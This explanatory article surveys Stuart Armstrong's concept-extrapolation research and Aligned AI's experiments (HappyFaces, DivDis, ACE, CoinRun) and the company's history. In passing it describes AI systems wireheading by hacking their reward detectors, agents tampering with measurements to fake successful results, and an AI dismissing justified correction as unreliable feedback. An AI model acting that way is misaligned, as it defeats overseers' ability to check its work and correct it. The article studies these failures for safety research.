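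A gentler form of conservatism gives each reading diminishing returns. Armstrong suggested to AXRP adding up the logarithms of the scores. If an AI devotes a share $s$ of its resources to happy people and the rest to videos, and each reading's score equals its share, it maximises

$$\ln s + \ln(1 - s),$$

which is highest at $s = 1/2$. The universe would contain a great many pointless videos and a great many happy people, and Armstrong would count that as a good outcome.

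Dividing resources among the readings looks less good as the list grows. If a thousand equally weighted readings compete for resources, each gets a thousandth. A commenter argued that a realistic model of the world would have exponentially many readings, leaving an exponentially small share for real people. Another replied that many of those readings would be variants of "make people happy", so only their combined share matters. If 30 of the thousand were such variants, real people would get about 3% of the resources. How well people fare therefore depends on how the designer counts and weights the readings. No experiment on a realistic model has measured people's share.

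### Preserving what training took for granted

Compromise can't help if the AI has overlooked something that never varied in training. An AI that learned to tell happy humans from sad ones might replace all humans with smiling robots, because all its examples, happy and sad, were human. Armstrong's remedy was to reward the AI for keeping the world similar to its training environment. *Conservative concept* applies the same idea to plans. If the training examples show someone moving a box across the floor, a plan that keeps to the floor is conservative, even if the AI can fly. A faulty measure of impact might allow an AI to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars, but dismantling stars for the paint would be unlike any training example, so the AI would not take that step automatically.

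In Armstrong's formalism, $Q(e)$ is the probability that the training model gives to an environment $e$. He defined a feature-preserving reward

$$R_M(e) = \log Q(e),$$

which is close to zero for common environments and very negative for rare ones. He then combined it with the training reward $R$, whose highest value in training is $\max R$:

$$C(e) = (\max R - R(e)) \cdot R_M(e).$$

He offered this as one definition among many, and it has a serious flaw. Where $R$ is at its maximum, the first factor is zero, so the penalty for unfamiliarity vanishes in the environments the AI is trying to reach. The table uses invented numbers and natural logarithms. $Q$ has a lower limit of one in a million because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

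| Environment | $R$ | $Q$ | $\log Q$ | $C$ | $R + 0.1\log Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy people | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Sad people | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| Smiling robots | 1 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Robots with wider smiles | 1.5 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | 6.9 | 0.12 |

Under $C$, smiling robots are exactly as good as happy people. If robots can exceed the highest reward seen in training, both factors become negative and the AI gains from unfamiliarity. Armstrong also mentioned using $R + \alpha C$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, but $C$ is still zero at the maximum, so the tie remains.

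Adding the penalty directly, as in the last column, repairs this example because an unfamiliar environment now loses points however high its reward. But robots that scored 2.5 would get about 1.12 and beat happy people again, unless the designer chose a larger $\alpha$. The logarithm also favours the single most probable environment, which may not be typical. If each of a hundred diners independently orders sushi with probability 0.6, the most likely exact combination is that all of them order it, and an AI that pursued $\log Q$ alone would try to bring that about.

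Armstrong expected any such reward to be far too restrictive. If time is one of the features, everything after the training period is unfamiliar. People who lack some feature that everyone in the training data shared would lower the AI's score. In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, he mentions a super-surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their post-operative pain at the usual level.

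He suggested two ways to loosen the restriction. Designers can add examples, such as robots labelled as bad, so that the difference shows up in $R$. They can also allow particular features to change. For instance, patients whose cancer treatment succeeded tend to live longer, complain of pain and pay more taxes, and the designers could tell the AI that it needn't preserve the last two. The designers have to choose these features themselves, because the data doesn't show which ones matter. In a record of successful taxi rides to the airport, every passenger arrives alive and every taxi is yellow, so the AI can't learn from the record alone that survival matters more than the taxi's colour.

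### Hacked detectors and broken vases

An AI wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. Franklin and colleagues note that the measuring system is usually much smaller than the thing it measures, which makes it an easier target. Armstrong treats wireheading as a case of splintering. A robot that sorts rubes and bleggs could represent each of five features twice, once as a property of the object and once as a signal from a detector. In training the two sets always agree. When the robot learns that it could alter a detector without altering the object, "sort the objects" and "produce the right signals" become separate readings of its reward. It can then ask for help or apply a rule against wireheading. Gorman and Armstrong presented an example of value extrapolation used this way at a 2022 conference.

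Armstrong hoped to write the rule as a formula that would detect when an AI had taken control of a small measuring system, without requiring much information about human values. He told the AXRP podcast there was a 40% chance that a good enough formula exists. He also warned that a separate alarm for changed circumstances would become another target for the AI to hack, so the checking has to be part of how the AI learns.

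He was more sceptical of formulas for preventing side effects, such as a cleaning robot smashing a vase. One approach, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that one such goal, which the system learned without human labels, was enough to discourage side effects in complex simulated environments, whereas earlier work in toy environments had needed many. Armstrong accepted that such measures work in typical situations, but argued that in more general ones the measured quantity no longer matches the agent's real power over the world, so the concept of a side effect splinters too.

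*AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* calls these methods "syntactic", because they limit how far the world moves from a baseline without considering what the objects in it mean to people. It discusses two test environments by Victoria Krakovna. In one, a robot has to reach its goal without knocking a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt. In the other, it should take a vase off the belt before the vase smashes, and not put it back afterwards to cancel out its own impact. The right behaviour depends on people wanting to eat the sushi and keep the vase.

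Armstrong planned to teach this by example. He would build many simulated environments, populate them with artificial "humans" who lead acceptable lives, and give the AI a chore to do there. The AI would learn what to leave alone by observing that people usually eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. He expected the first version to be too cautious and planned to relax it in the next stage. A commenter pointed to earlier work that inferred preferences from the state in which people leave their surroundings. Both methods rely on common practice being roughly acceptable, so an AI in a town where most drivers speed would learn to preserve speeding.

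### Choosing an extension automatically

Armstrong's long-term aim was for the AI to extend its own goals. He told AXRP that it might take the simplest extension at each step, use an idealised form of human feedback, extend people's everyday values and then fit them to their meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences. He didn't know which would work best and thought some might fail immediately. To combine several criteria, he suggested minimising an "energy", as in his 2019 toy models, with penalties for complexity, for clashing with meta-preferences and for reversing a value without reason.

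Armstrong's formal theory translates between an old model and a new one, as with the gas laws, and can measure how far their predictions differ. That distance shows how wrong the old model was, but the theory doesn't determine which feature of the new model a goal should be extended to.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Armstrong on how a program would rule out absurd extensions. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows nearly every day, and each time it does, an AI is in a situation it has never met. Suppose a man wants a high bank balance. His wish could be extended to mean that he will always want one, or that he will want a low balance once the blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point the two extensions are exact opposites, so no compromise can satisfy both.

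Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but said the number of useful extensions does not keep growing. He called conservative combination a placeholder and conceded that it fails for directly opposed values. A goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, since the AI can produce some of each, but a goal of causing suffering does not. He added that there should be evidence before a real reversal. For example, the man might have said he planned to empty his account.

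Filan asked how to write that as code. Armstrong answered that strange extensions tend to cancel. For every reading on which the man's wish reverses, there is another on which it doubles. But the average of a value and its opposite is zero, Filan objected, so why wouldn't the AI end up not caring at all? Let the present strength of the wish be 1, and give reversal and doubling a probability of $p$ each. The average is

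$$(1 - 2p) \times 1 + p \times (-1) + p \times 2 = 1 - p,$$

so the wish survives, slightly weaker. But this depends on doubling being as probable as reversal, and Filan wanted to know where such probabilities come from.

Armstrong compared the problem to induction in science, which also needs prior assumptions. He would appeal to simplicity (without relying on it too much), to the fact that human values don't generally flip like this, and to what people would say if asked. He acknowledged that, by his own theorem, what people say is evidence about their values only if one first assumes the two are connected. He was also willing for programmers to add a rule by hand and test it. They already do this without noticing, for example when they make a filter treat lists as probable clickbait, which involves judging which articles are bad for their readers.

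Armstrong saw an advantage in handling one change at a time, because a method for carrying goals across a change has to cope only with the next one. Two imperfect methods may also together handle a case that defeats either alone. On the usual view, an alignment method has to work through every future change, so an imperfect one is almost useless. The risk of going one change at a time is that errors accumulate. If each transition independently had a 99% chance of success, an AI would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred without a failure.

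An AI that extends its own goals might not accept correction. Armstrong told the AXRP podcast that corrigibility is an extrapolated concept, the idea of a well-intentioned assistant extended to superhuman ability. He thinks most methods for achieving it replace one utility function with another, while he wants changes that look in retrospect like ordinary learning from evidence. He counts human feedback as reliable when it points towards the true human value function, but a designer can't check that in advance because nobody has the function. An AI that had extended its goals badly could therefore dismiss a justified complaint as unreliable feedback.

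### When people have no answer either

An AI meant to make people happy can learn from them that videos of happy people aren't what they wanted. Asking them won't settle whether someone with no continuity of experience could be happy, because they don't know. The concept of honour raises both kinds of question. Homer could probably have told a machine whether a man gained honour by secretly paying poets to praise him. But he might not have known whether someone of great integrity in a society without ranks had honour, because reputation, rank and integrity had never separated far enough for him to have to choose between them.

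Armstrong told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value" to settle how an AI should extend its concepts to new situations, so no theory guarantees either success or failure. He wants an extension that is "adequate, and survivable". On this view, a correct extension agrees with the clear old cases, avoids answers that everyone can see are bad, and respects people's views about how their values should change. Several incompatible extensions might meet these conditions.

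Some concepts have no real successor. The ancient theory of four elements left no modern version of "air" or "fire" as physical principles, though its prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds. Armstrong's favourite example of successfully extending a concept is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He also admires legal equality, which people distilled from scattered, contradictory feelings about fairness, though he admits that people starting again from the same feelings might arrive at something else. Human rights were fairly easy to extend because a clear gap separates humans from other animals. It would have been harder if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. One solution in such cases is to avoid creating the borderline beings.

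These examples look like successes to people who live with the results. Armstrong acknowledged that judging whether a concept has extended well requires values, which also have to extend. Women's suffrage helped form the views of people who approve of it today, and an AI that transformed people's values could also leave them approving of the change. Later approval is therefore weak evidence that a concept extended well, and it matters more whether people could understand and resist each step as it happened. A commenter on the founding post noted that humans have extended their values among others of similar power, who could punish the worst failures. Armstrong said he put little weight on the human precedent, except as something to investigate.

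### Is this the whole of alignment?

When Armstrong announced the company in February 2022, he called value extrapolation necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. *We're Aligned AI, AMA* repeated this on 1 March and described the problem as the bottleneck of AI safety research. *Concept extrapolation key posts* credits one of his earlier essays with showing that it is both necessary and almost sufficient. He thought it necessary because a powerful AI will encounter situations for which human morality has no settled answer. He thought it almost sufficient because an AI with this skill could draw correct conclusions from imperfect human data. Value extrapolation would also make other methods workable. For instance, if a designer could safely extend the concept of "impact", low-impact AI would work without a full account of human values.

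A reader who had followed Armstrong's work for years downvoted the announcement. The reader would have welcomed a business built on promising ideas, but the post claimed much more and didn't say what had changed. Armstrong answered that the problem felt central in a way that others had not, and that he and his colleagues had generated some key concepts. The complaint was fair, because his answer gave reasons to work on the problem but no new result.

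The claim also depends on what it means to solve value extrapolation. If it means that an AI extends human values acceptably in every situation it will meet, then solving it is sufficient almost by definition, and a commenter made roughly this point. Armstrong said that knowing the problem was solved would require understanding how the algorithm works and proving theorems about it, as well as watching its behaviour. He compared this to NASA in 1968, when engineers could be fairly confident of a moon landing because they had solved the component problems and tested what they could. The evidence he listed included an AI that could run a school from a set of moral principles, failed attempts to break the method, inspection of the system's internals, and strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations. The commenter thought everyone in the field already aimed for most of this. Only the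 theoretical arguments seemed new, and the commenter doubted that anyone could produce them, since predicting how values will extend looks about as hard as understanding how machines generalise at all.

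## Has concept extrapolation worked in trained systems?

Aligned AI's experiments tested whether a trained system could find more than one interpretation of a goal or label that fitted its training, and whether it could then act on the right one. This is a much smaller problem than extending human values.

Suppose someone trains an image classifier on photographs in which every lion is on dry grass and every husky is in snow. A classifier that uses only the background would label them all correctly. Given a new photograph of a husky on dry grass, a classifier that learned to recognise animals would label it a husky, and one that learned to recognise backgrounds would label it a lion. Most users would want the classifier to recognise the animal, but someone mapping snow cover could have divided the training photographs into the same two groups.

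In the usual test for concept extrapolation, a system receives labelled examples in which two features always coincide and unlabelled examples in which they sometimes don't. It has to produce two classifiers, one for each feature. A person can then choose between them by labelling a single example in which the features don't coincide, such as a husky on grass.

Aligned AI built a benchmark of this kind called HappyFaces, which it announced in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always say "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always say "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations. The mix rate is the proportion of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict, so a mix rate of 10% means 100 conflicts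 in 1,000 images. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the system has fewer examples that separate the features.

The company scores a method by averaging the accuracy of its two classifiers on images in which all four combinations are equally common. If both classifiers read the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time, for an average of 0.75. Only a score above 0.75 is evidence that a method has separated the features. The announcement compared two of the company's own methods with an existing one. The best results were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

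A commenter thought the HappyFaces task seemed more like clustering, the standard problem of sorting unlabelled data into groups, than like coping with new circumstances. One could sort the images into four groups, match two of them to the labelled examples and work out both classifiers from there. The commenter also asked how to stop entrants from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only faces and the other only words. Aligned AI answered that this would be cheating, because it would use the entrant's own knowledge of the features. The commenter replied that a customer buying a safety system would want it to contain such knowledge. Aligned AI said it had intended the benchmark as a toy model of a tool for systems already in use, which would help their engineers when features separated unexpectedly. HappyFaces tests only part of that job, because entrants know in advance that there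 are exactly two readings to find.

### How can a network learn two readings?

The existing method in that comparison was DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed at Stanford. It belongs to a family of methods called diversification, which train several predictors to agree on the labelled data and differ on the unlabelled data, and then choose among them. DivDis uses one neural network with several "heads", which are output layers that each give their own answer. Most of the experiments used two. For the lions and huskies, it would work like this:

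1. Both heads learn to label the training photographs correctly.
2. At the same time, training pushes their answers on the unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's.
3. An optional penalty discourages a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled photographs the same label.
4. A person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the program keeps the head that got more of them right.

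It might seem simpler in step 2 to reward disagreement. But a head that reversed every answer the other gave on the unlabelled photographs would disagree with it completely while relying on the same feature. DivDis instead minimises the mutual information between the heads' answers $a$ and $b$,

$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)},$$

which is zero when the answers are independent and high when one determines the other.

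Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water. In the labelled images, they kept only waterbirds on water and land birds on land. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a method handled worst. Two networks trained independently in the ordinary way scored 34.8%. Adding only the last step of DivDis, which uses a few labels to choose between the predictors, raised this to 36.0%. The full method scored 82.4%.

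These figures support Armstrong's view that finding the readings may be harder than choosing among them. Ordinary networks tend to learn whichever feature is easiest, so if you train several, most learn the same rule. Having a person pick the best one then helps very little.

Once a network has found both readings, choosing between them can take little extra labelling. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled images, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. On test images in which digits and vehicles were uncorrelated, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis got more than 75% right. A single label was enough to identify the better head. A person could also choose without labelling anything new, because a standard visualisation showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

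DivDis can favour the wrong pair of heads when conflicts are rare. Suppose 100 photographs are unlabelled: 45 huskies in snow, 45 lions on grass, 5 huskies on grass and 5 lions in snow. The correct pair of heads, one for animals and one for backgrounds, disagrees on 10 of them. Each head gives each label half the time, so two independent heads would disagree on 50. The correct pair has a mutual information of about 0.37, so DivDis would give a better score to a pair that disagreed on another 40 photographs. The HappyFaces announcement accordingly notes that DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%.

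### What does ACE do differently?

Aligned AI called its method the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). In the version described in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), the user sets a minimum mix rate, and ACE requires the heads to disagree confidently on only that share of the unlabelled data.

With a minimum of 10% in the example above, ACE looks for the 5 photographs on which the heads come closest to answering "husky" and "lion" respectively. Call this set $A$. It also finds the set $B$ of 5 photographs on which they come closest to the reverse. It then trains the heads to minimise

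$$-\frac{1}{100}\Bigl[\sum_{i \in A}\ln\bigl(p_1^{\text{husky}}(x_i)\,p_2^{\text{lion}}(x_i)\bigr) + \sum_{i \in B}\ln\bigl(p_1^{\text{lion}}(x_i)\,p_2^{\text{husky}}(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities the two heads give to a label for photograph $x_i$. The other 90 photographs don't enter the formula, so the heads may agree about them. If the animal head and the background head are both certain, every product is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the correct pair gets the best possible score. In practice the program raises the minimum gradually from zero as training proceeds.

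Daniels and colleagues prove that each method gives the correct pair its best score only under certain conditions. One of these methods is D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini and colleagues, 2022).

| Method | What it rewards on unlabelled data | Mix rates at which the correct pair scores best |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Independent answers | One value only (50% if both features are evenly balanced) |
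| D-BAT | Disagreement on every example | 100% only |
| ACE | Confident disagreement on a minimum share | Any rate at or above the minimum |

This condition doesn't guarantee success, because other pairs may score equally well. A network trained only on the labelled photographs meets it trivially, since a pair that uses only the background scores as well on those photographs as the correct pair. ACE can also fail if the user sets the minimum too high. With a minimum of 30% in the example, the heads would have to disagree on 30 photographs, but only 10 contain genuine conflicts, so training would push the correct heads to mislabel another 20.

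In tests on six datasets with complete correlations (one of points on a grid, four of images and one of sentences), ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the minimum was below but fairly close to the true mix rate. Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds data, in which a few labelled images break the correlation. With a minimum of 50%, ACE identified the bird correctly in 92.8% of test images and the background in 90.7%. DivDis scored 91.0% and 72.9%, so ACE's main advantage was in recovering the second reading, the background. On the combination of bird and background that each method's bird classifier handled worst, ACE scored 70.9% and DivDis 67.7%, but DivDis's results varied so much between runs that this difference may be chance.

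ACE's results in the same experiment depended heavily on the minimum. With a minimum of 10%, its scores for birds and backgrounds fell to 88.9% and 74.0%, and its score on the worst combination fell to 53.9%, well below DivDis's.

A user who doesn't know the true mix rate could try many minimums and find the point where the heads can no longer fit them. This worked very well on artificially combined images and moderately well on realistic ones. However, Daniels and colleagues chose the cut-off for "no longer fit" using the true mix rates and test results, which a real user wouldn't have. They also used one version of the formula for datasets with balanced classes and another for unbalanced ones, and this choice greatly affected accuracy.

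ACE does have an advantage in choosing which of several trained networks to keep. Accuracy on the labelled photographs is useless for this, because a network that uses only the background classifies them all correctly. For ACE, the combined score on labelled and unlabelled data tracked accuracy in the final test almost perfectly, and it needs no new labels.

### Can it detect a faked result?

Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to a problem closer to Armstrong's original concerns: telling real successes from faked ones when an AI agent may have altered the measurements that people use to check its work. On trusted examples the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" coincide, as animal and background did. On untrusted examples the measurements can look good even when the outcome is bad.

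The researchers used two small language models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, each with its own dataset. They scored every method by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the Diamond in a Vault dataset, the best existing method scored 0.985 and ACE came within 0.01 of it. On Generated Stories, ACE scored below the best existing method's 0.961 but clearly above DivDis and two simple baselines.

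The best method learns from untrusted cases in which several measurements contradict each other, which suggests that an agent tried to tamper and partly failed. ACE didn't use those contradictions, so it might still work against an agent too sophisticated to leave any, though the researchers didn't test this. They also built into ACE the fact that agents in these datasets never tamper when the outcome is already good. This rules out one of the two ways the heads could disagree. It also determines which head to trust, because the true answer must be "bad" wherever they differ.

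Heads that are forced to disagree may disagree about the wrong thing. In the animal example, one head might learn to tell photographs taken at dusk from those taken at noon, as long as it still labelled the training photographs correctly. Daniels and colleagues list this problem as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations, along with its sensitivity to the minimum mix rate.

*Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found related problems in this family of methods. On Waterbirds and another standard image dataset, accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points when the second-best learning algorithm was used instead of the best one. Which algorithm was best also depended on the unlabelled data available, and adding more hypotheses didn't solve these problems in practice. These results suggest that training twenty heads instead of two won't be enough to protect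 against a missed reading.

Another limitation is that someone has to collect unlabelled examples, such as photographs of huskies on grass, before the program can learn from them. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train networks to disagree without a separate set of unfamiliar examples.

### What happened in CoinRun?

A classifier that relies on an image's background merely mislabels the image, but an agent with the same fault may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting does nothing sensible.

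Their best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They found similar results in mazes. One agent, trained to find a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests.

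Armstrong and his colleagues took up the CoinRun challenge in 2023. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define the failure using two reward functions, the intended $R$ and a proxy $R'$. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ the test levels, and let $\pi^R$ be a policy that maximises $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralises if

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \quad \text{but} \quad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

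The agent acts everywhere as if it is maximising $R'$, "get to the right-hand end", and only in training does this look the same as maximising $R$, "get the coin". In the terms of the 2020 theory, the move to the test levels splinters the training reward, and $R$ and $R'$ are its two natural refactorings.

The standard agent trained for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin on the right. The ACE agent also trained on levels of this kind, and then went through four further stages:

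1. It explored 50 test levels, moving mainly right, and saved the images from its first 50 timesteps in each. It received no reward there.
2. The ACE algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, $R_0$ and $R_1$, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
3. The program could show a person one high-scoring image for each hypothesis. The person chose the image that matched the intended goal, which supplied a single bit of information.
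4. The agent trained for another 100,000 timesteps on levels with randomly placed coins. It used its own estimate of $R_1$ as the reward.

The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$ without a human choosing between them, a simple form of the compromise between readings that Armstrong had recommended. For comparison, a baseline program switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The standard agent and the ACE agent each faced 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

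| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline | Gain over the standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 points | – |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 6.29 points |
| ACE | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 12.57 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the ACE result as "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". This compares the two agents' margins over the baseline (16.20 and 3.63 percentage points, a ratio of about 4.5), not their total coins. The ACE agent got about 21% more coins than the standard agent, a difference of 12.57 percentage points.

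Subtracting a baseline makes sense because an agent running right will often hit a coin by accident. But the ratio is very sensitive to the baseline when the standard agent's margin over it is so small. With the same two agents, and the same gain of 12.57 points, the improvement would have been twelve-fold if the rightward program had collected 58% of the coins and 2.4-fold if it had collected 50%.

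With 50,000 test levels, chance variation between levels accounts for only about 0.2 points, so the gain is real for these particular agents. The paper gives a single figure for each agent and doesn't report how much the results would vary between training runs.

The ACE agent's behaviour in individual levels also suggests that it was pursuing the coin. In one level, the standard agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin. In another, monsters blocked the route to the right. The standard agent stayed where it was, but the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin.

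### How much does the CoinRun result prove?

The person who chose between the two images provided information about what the reward should be. Armstrong and colleagues' statement that the agent received no reward information in the new levels is therefore true only of the game's own reward. The prudent agent is a better test of what the system could do without help. It gained 6.29 points over the standard agent, about half of the full improvement. However, the human choice took very little effort, and a designer would usually be glad to answer one such question.

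Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agents also saw images from 50 levels with misplaced coins and then practised on such levels for 100,000 timesteps. Some of the gain could have come from this practice with the unfamiliar layouts. An agent with the same extra practice and a reward for going right would have been a useful control, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't include an agent trained on the test levels with the true reward, so we can't tell how many of the 28.3% of coins that ACE missed it could realistically have collected.

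Requiring access to the test levels is a serious limitation for a robot that must act correctly the first time it meets a new situation. CoinRun agents can explore safely because losing a level does no harm. An AI unsure whether its goal was to make people happy or to make videos of happy people could not safely find out by trying both.

The game also suits the method unusually well. It has two plausible readings of the reward, and a person can tell them apart at a glance from a picture. Neither would be true of a concept like honour. Armstrong and colleagues tried ACE on only one game. They called that "a good start" and expected ACE to solve many other tests of goal misgeneralisation, though their title, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, suggests much more confidence.

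Outsiders couldn't check ACE using the 2023 paper, which calls the algorithm proprietary and describes it only as using unlabelled data and diversification. The 2025 paper gives a formula for training classifiers, so others can test that version independently. But it includes no reinforcement-learning agents, so it doesn't confirm the CoinRun figures. It also isn't independent of Aligned AI, since the company partly funded it and Armstrong, Maranhão and Gorman co-wrote both papers.

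### Would more varied training be enough?

Langosco and colleagues had already found a simpler way to reduce the failure in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it, and raising that percentage helped further. A designer who foresees that coins may move can therefore avoid most of the problem without a new algorithm.

This doesn't make ACE redundant, because the two methods start from different information. Agents trained on varied levels received the true reward when they reached a misplaced coin, while ACE had to infer the possible rewards. Varying the training also requires the designer to anticipate what to vary. In the maze with the yellow line, the designer would have had to foresee that the colour and shape might stop appearing together.

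In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from rare exceptions in training. They consider a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes and reaching it earns 1 point, a mouse that always runs to the corner scores about 0.99 on average, while one that looks for the cheese scores at most 1. Ordinary training optimises the average score but never finds a perfect policy, so it may produce a mouse that always runs to the corner.

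Their alternative judges a policy by its worst-case regret, which is the furthest it falls short of the best possible score in any maze. During training, an adversary program chooses mazes that make the policy's regret as high as possible. If the mouse runs to the corner, the adversary would keep choosing mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and the mouse's average regret would rise from 0.01 to nearly 1. To reduce it, the mouse has to learn to find the cheese.

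They prove that training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in use if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score and the mazes where the goals call for different behaviour make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the training mazes. They also prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best score in use, however rare those mazes were in training. This guarantee assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mazes.

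Real adversaries are less capable. In experiments on small grids, ordinary training needed the cheese to be outside the corner in about 10% of mazes, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The most advanced adversary, which could edit existing mazes and calculate the exact regret, prevented the failure in all three games tested, even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. But when it had to estimate regret from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. In that game, high scores were hard to reach by chance in the levels that separated the goals, so the adversary underestimated the regret.

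All these methods need a correct reward in the unusual levels. This is easy to provide for cheese, because its location is recorded in the program. For "make people happy", nobody has written down the right answer for the unusual cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may specify rewards wrongly in such cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there. Armstrong meant concept extrapolation to solve this problem. An adversary that searches for levels where two interpretations of the goal differ, combined with a method like ACE for identifying those interpretations, might work better than either alone, but neither group tested the combination.

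Even together, they would need collected or simulated data in which the features separate. A machine trained on medical records from 1900 would have no examples, labelled or unlabelled, of patients whose hearts surgeons had stopped and restarted. The HappyFaces announcement sets a more ambitious long-term aim of recognising the ambiguity from a single image, or from a hypothetical image that the system predicts before seeing one.

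## What did Aligned AI do as a company?

Gorman and Armstrong founded a company because they wanted safety methods to reach more than a few leading laboratories. While they were research collaborators, Gorman used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar developers would build it in, and she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" She told this story in March 2022, when an EA Forum reader asked why Aligned AI wasn't a charity. She also hoped that a company could recruit talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate part of their earnings, by letting them earn money while working on the problem directly.

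The founders registered the company on 13 December 2021, two months before they announced it. Companies House, the British company register, lists it in *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* as a private limited company, the usual form for a small business. That form doesn't commit a company to a public purpose. The EA Forum's term "benefit corporation" implies such a commitment, which would have to come from Aligned AI's own rules or its owners.

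### Selling safety to ordinary businesses

The founders planned to begin with "alignment as a service" for limited AI systems. They wanted their methods used throughout the software industry before anyone developed artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They expected customers to value software that doesn't misbehave as soon as circumstances change, and that asks for guidance when its goal becomes ambiguous. For example, the maker of the email filter that failed in Lisbon might pay for a version that asked its owner about the first few Portuguese messages. The founders intended to turn research into products only if this wouldn't disproportionately advance AI's capabilities.

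The same reader asked why companies would buy such a product if governments didn't regulate the problem. Gorman compared it to computer-aided design software, which is useful even without regulations because engineers want their bridges to stay up. She argued that AI companies would also pay to avoid bad publicity and legal settlements.

This is a good reason to buy protection against failures that would cost the buyer money. It applies less well to the danger that led the founders to start the company. They believed AI threatened humanity's existence, and a business that adds slightly to that risk bears almost none of the expected harm. Sales could still help reduce the risk if the methods that prevent failures in an email filter also work in far more powerful systems.

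Some readers of the announcement wondered what the company could already sell. One asked whether it could align a language model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and roughly what that would cost. Armstrong told the reader to contact Gorman on LinkedIn. Others advised the founders to hire people with sales experience and offer help with bias and privacy, which companies already wanted. Another reader worried that the demands of immediate deployment would distract the founders from problems specific to very capable AI.

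During the question session in March, Armstrong said he expected a tenth of a solution to bring more than a tenth of the benefit, because value extrapolation would make most other safety methods easier. He also said the plan could be hindered if capabilities advanced so quickly that a superintelligence arrived before the work was ready, or if the best algorithms became harder to interpret.

One questioner pressed him with a story in which some very stupid humans use an empty room with a chessboard to teach an AI which rooms with chessboards they prefer. The AI learns this well and then goes outside. Even if it notices the difference and alerts the humans, they can't review all the new data or understand the concepts it is forming. They also believe they have already taught it everything of moral importance.

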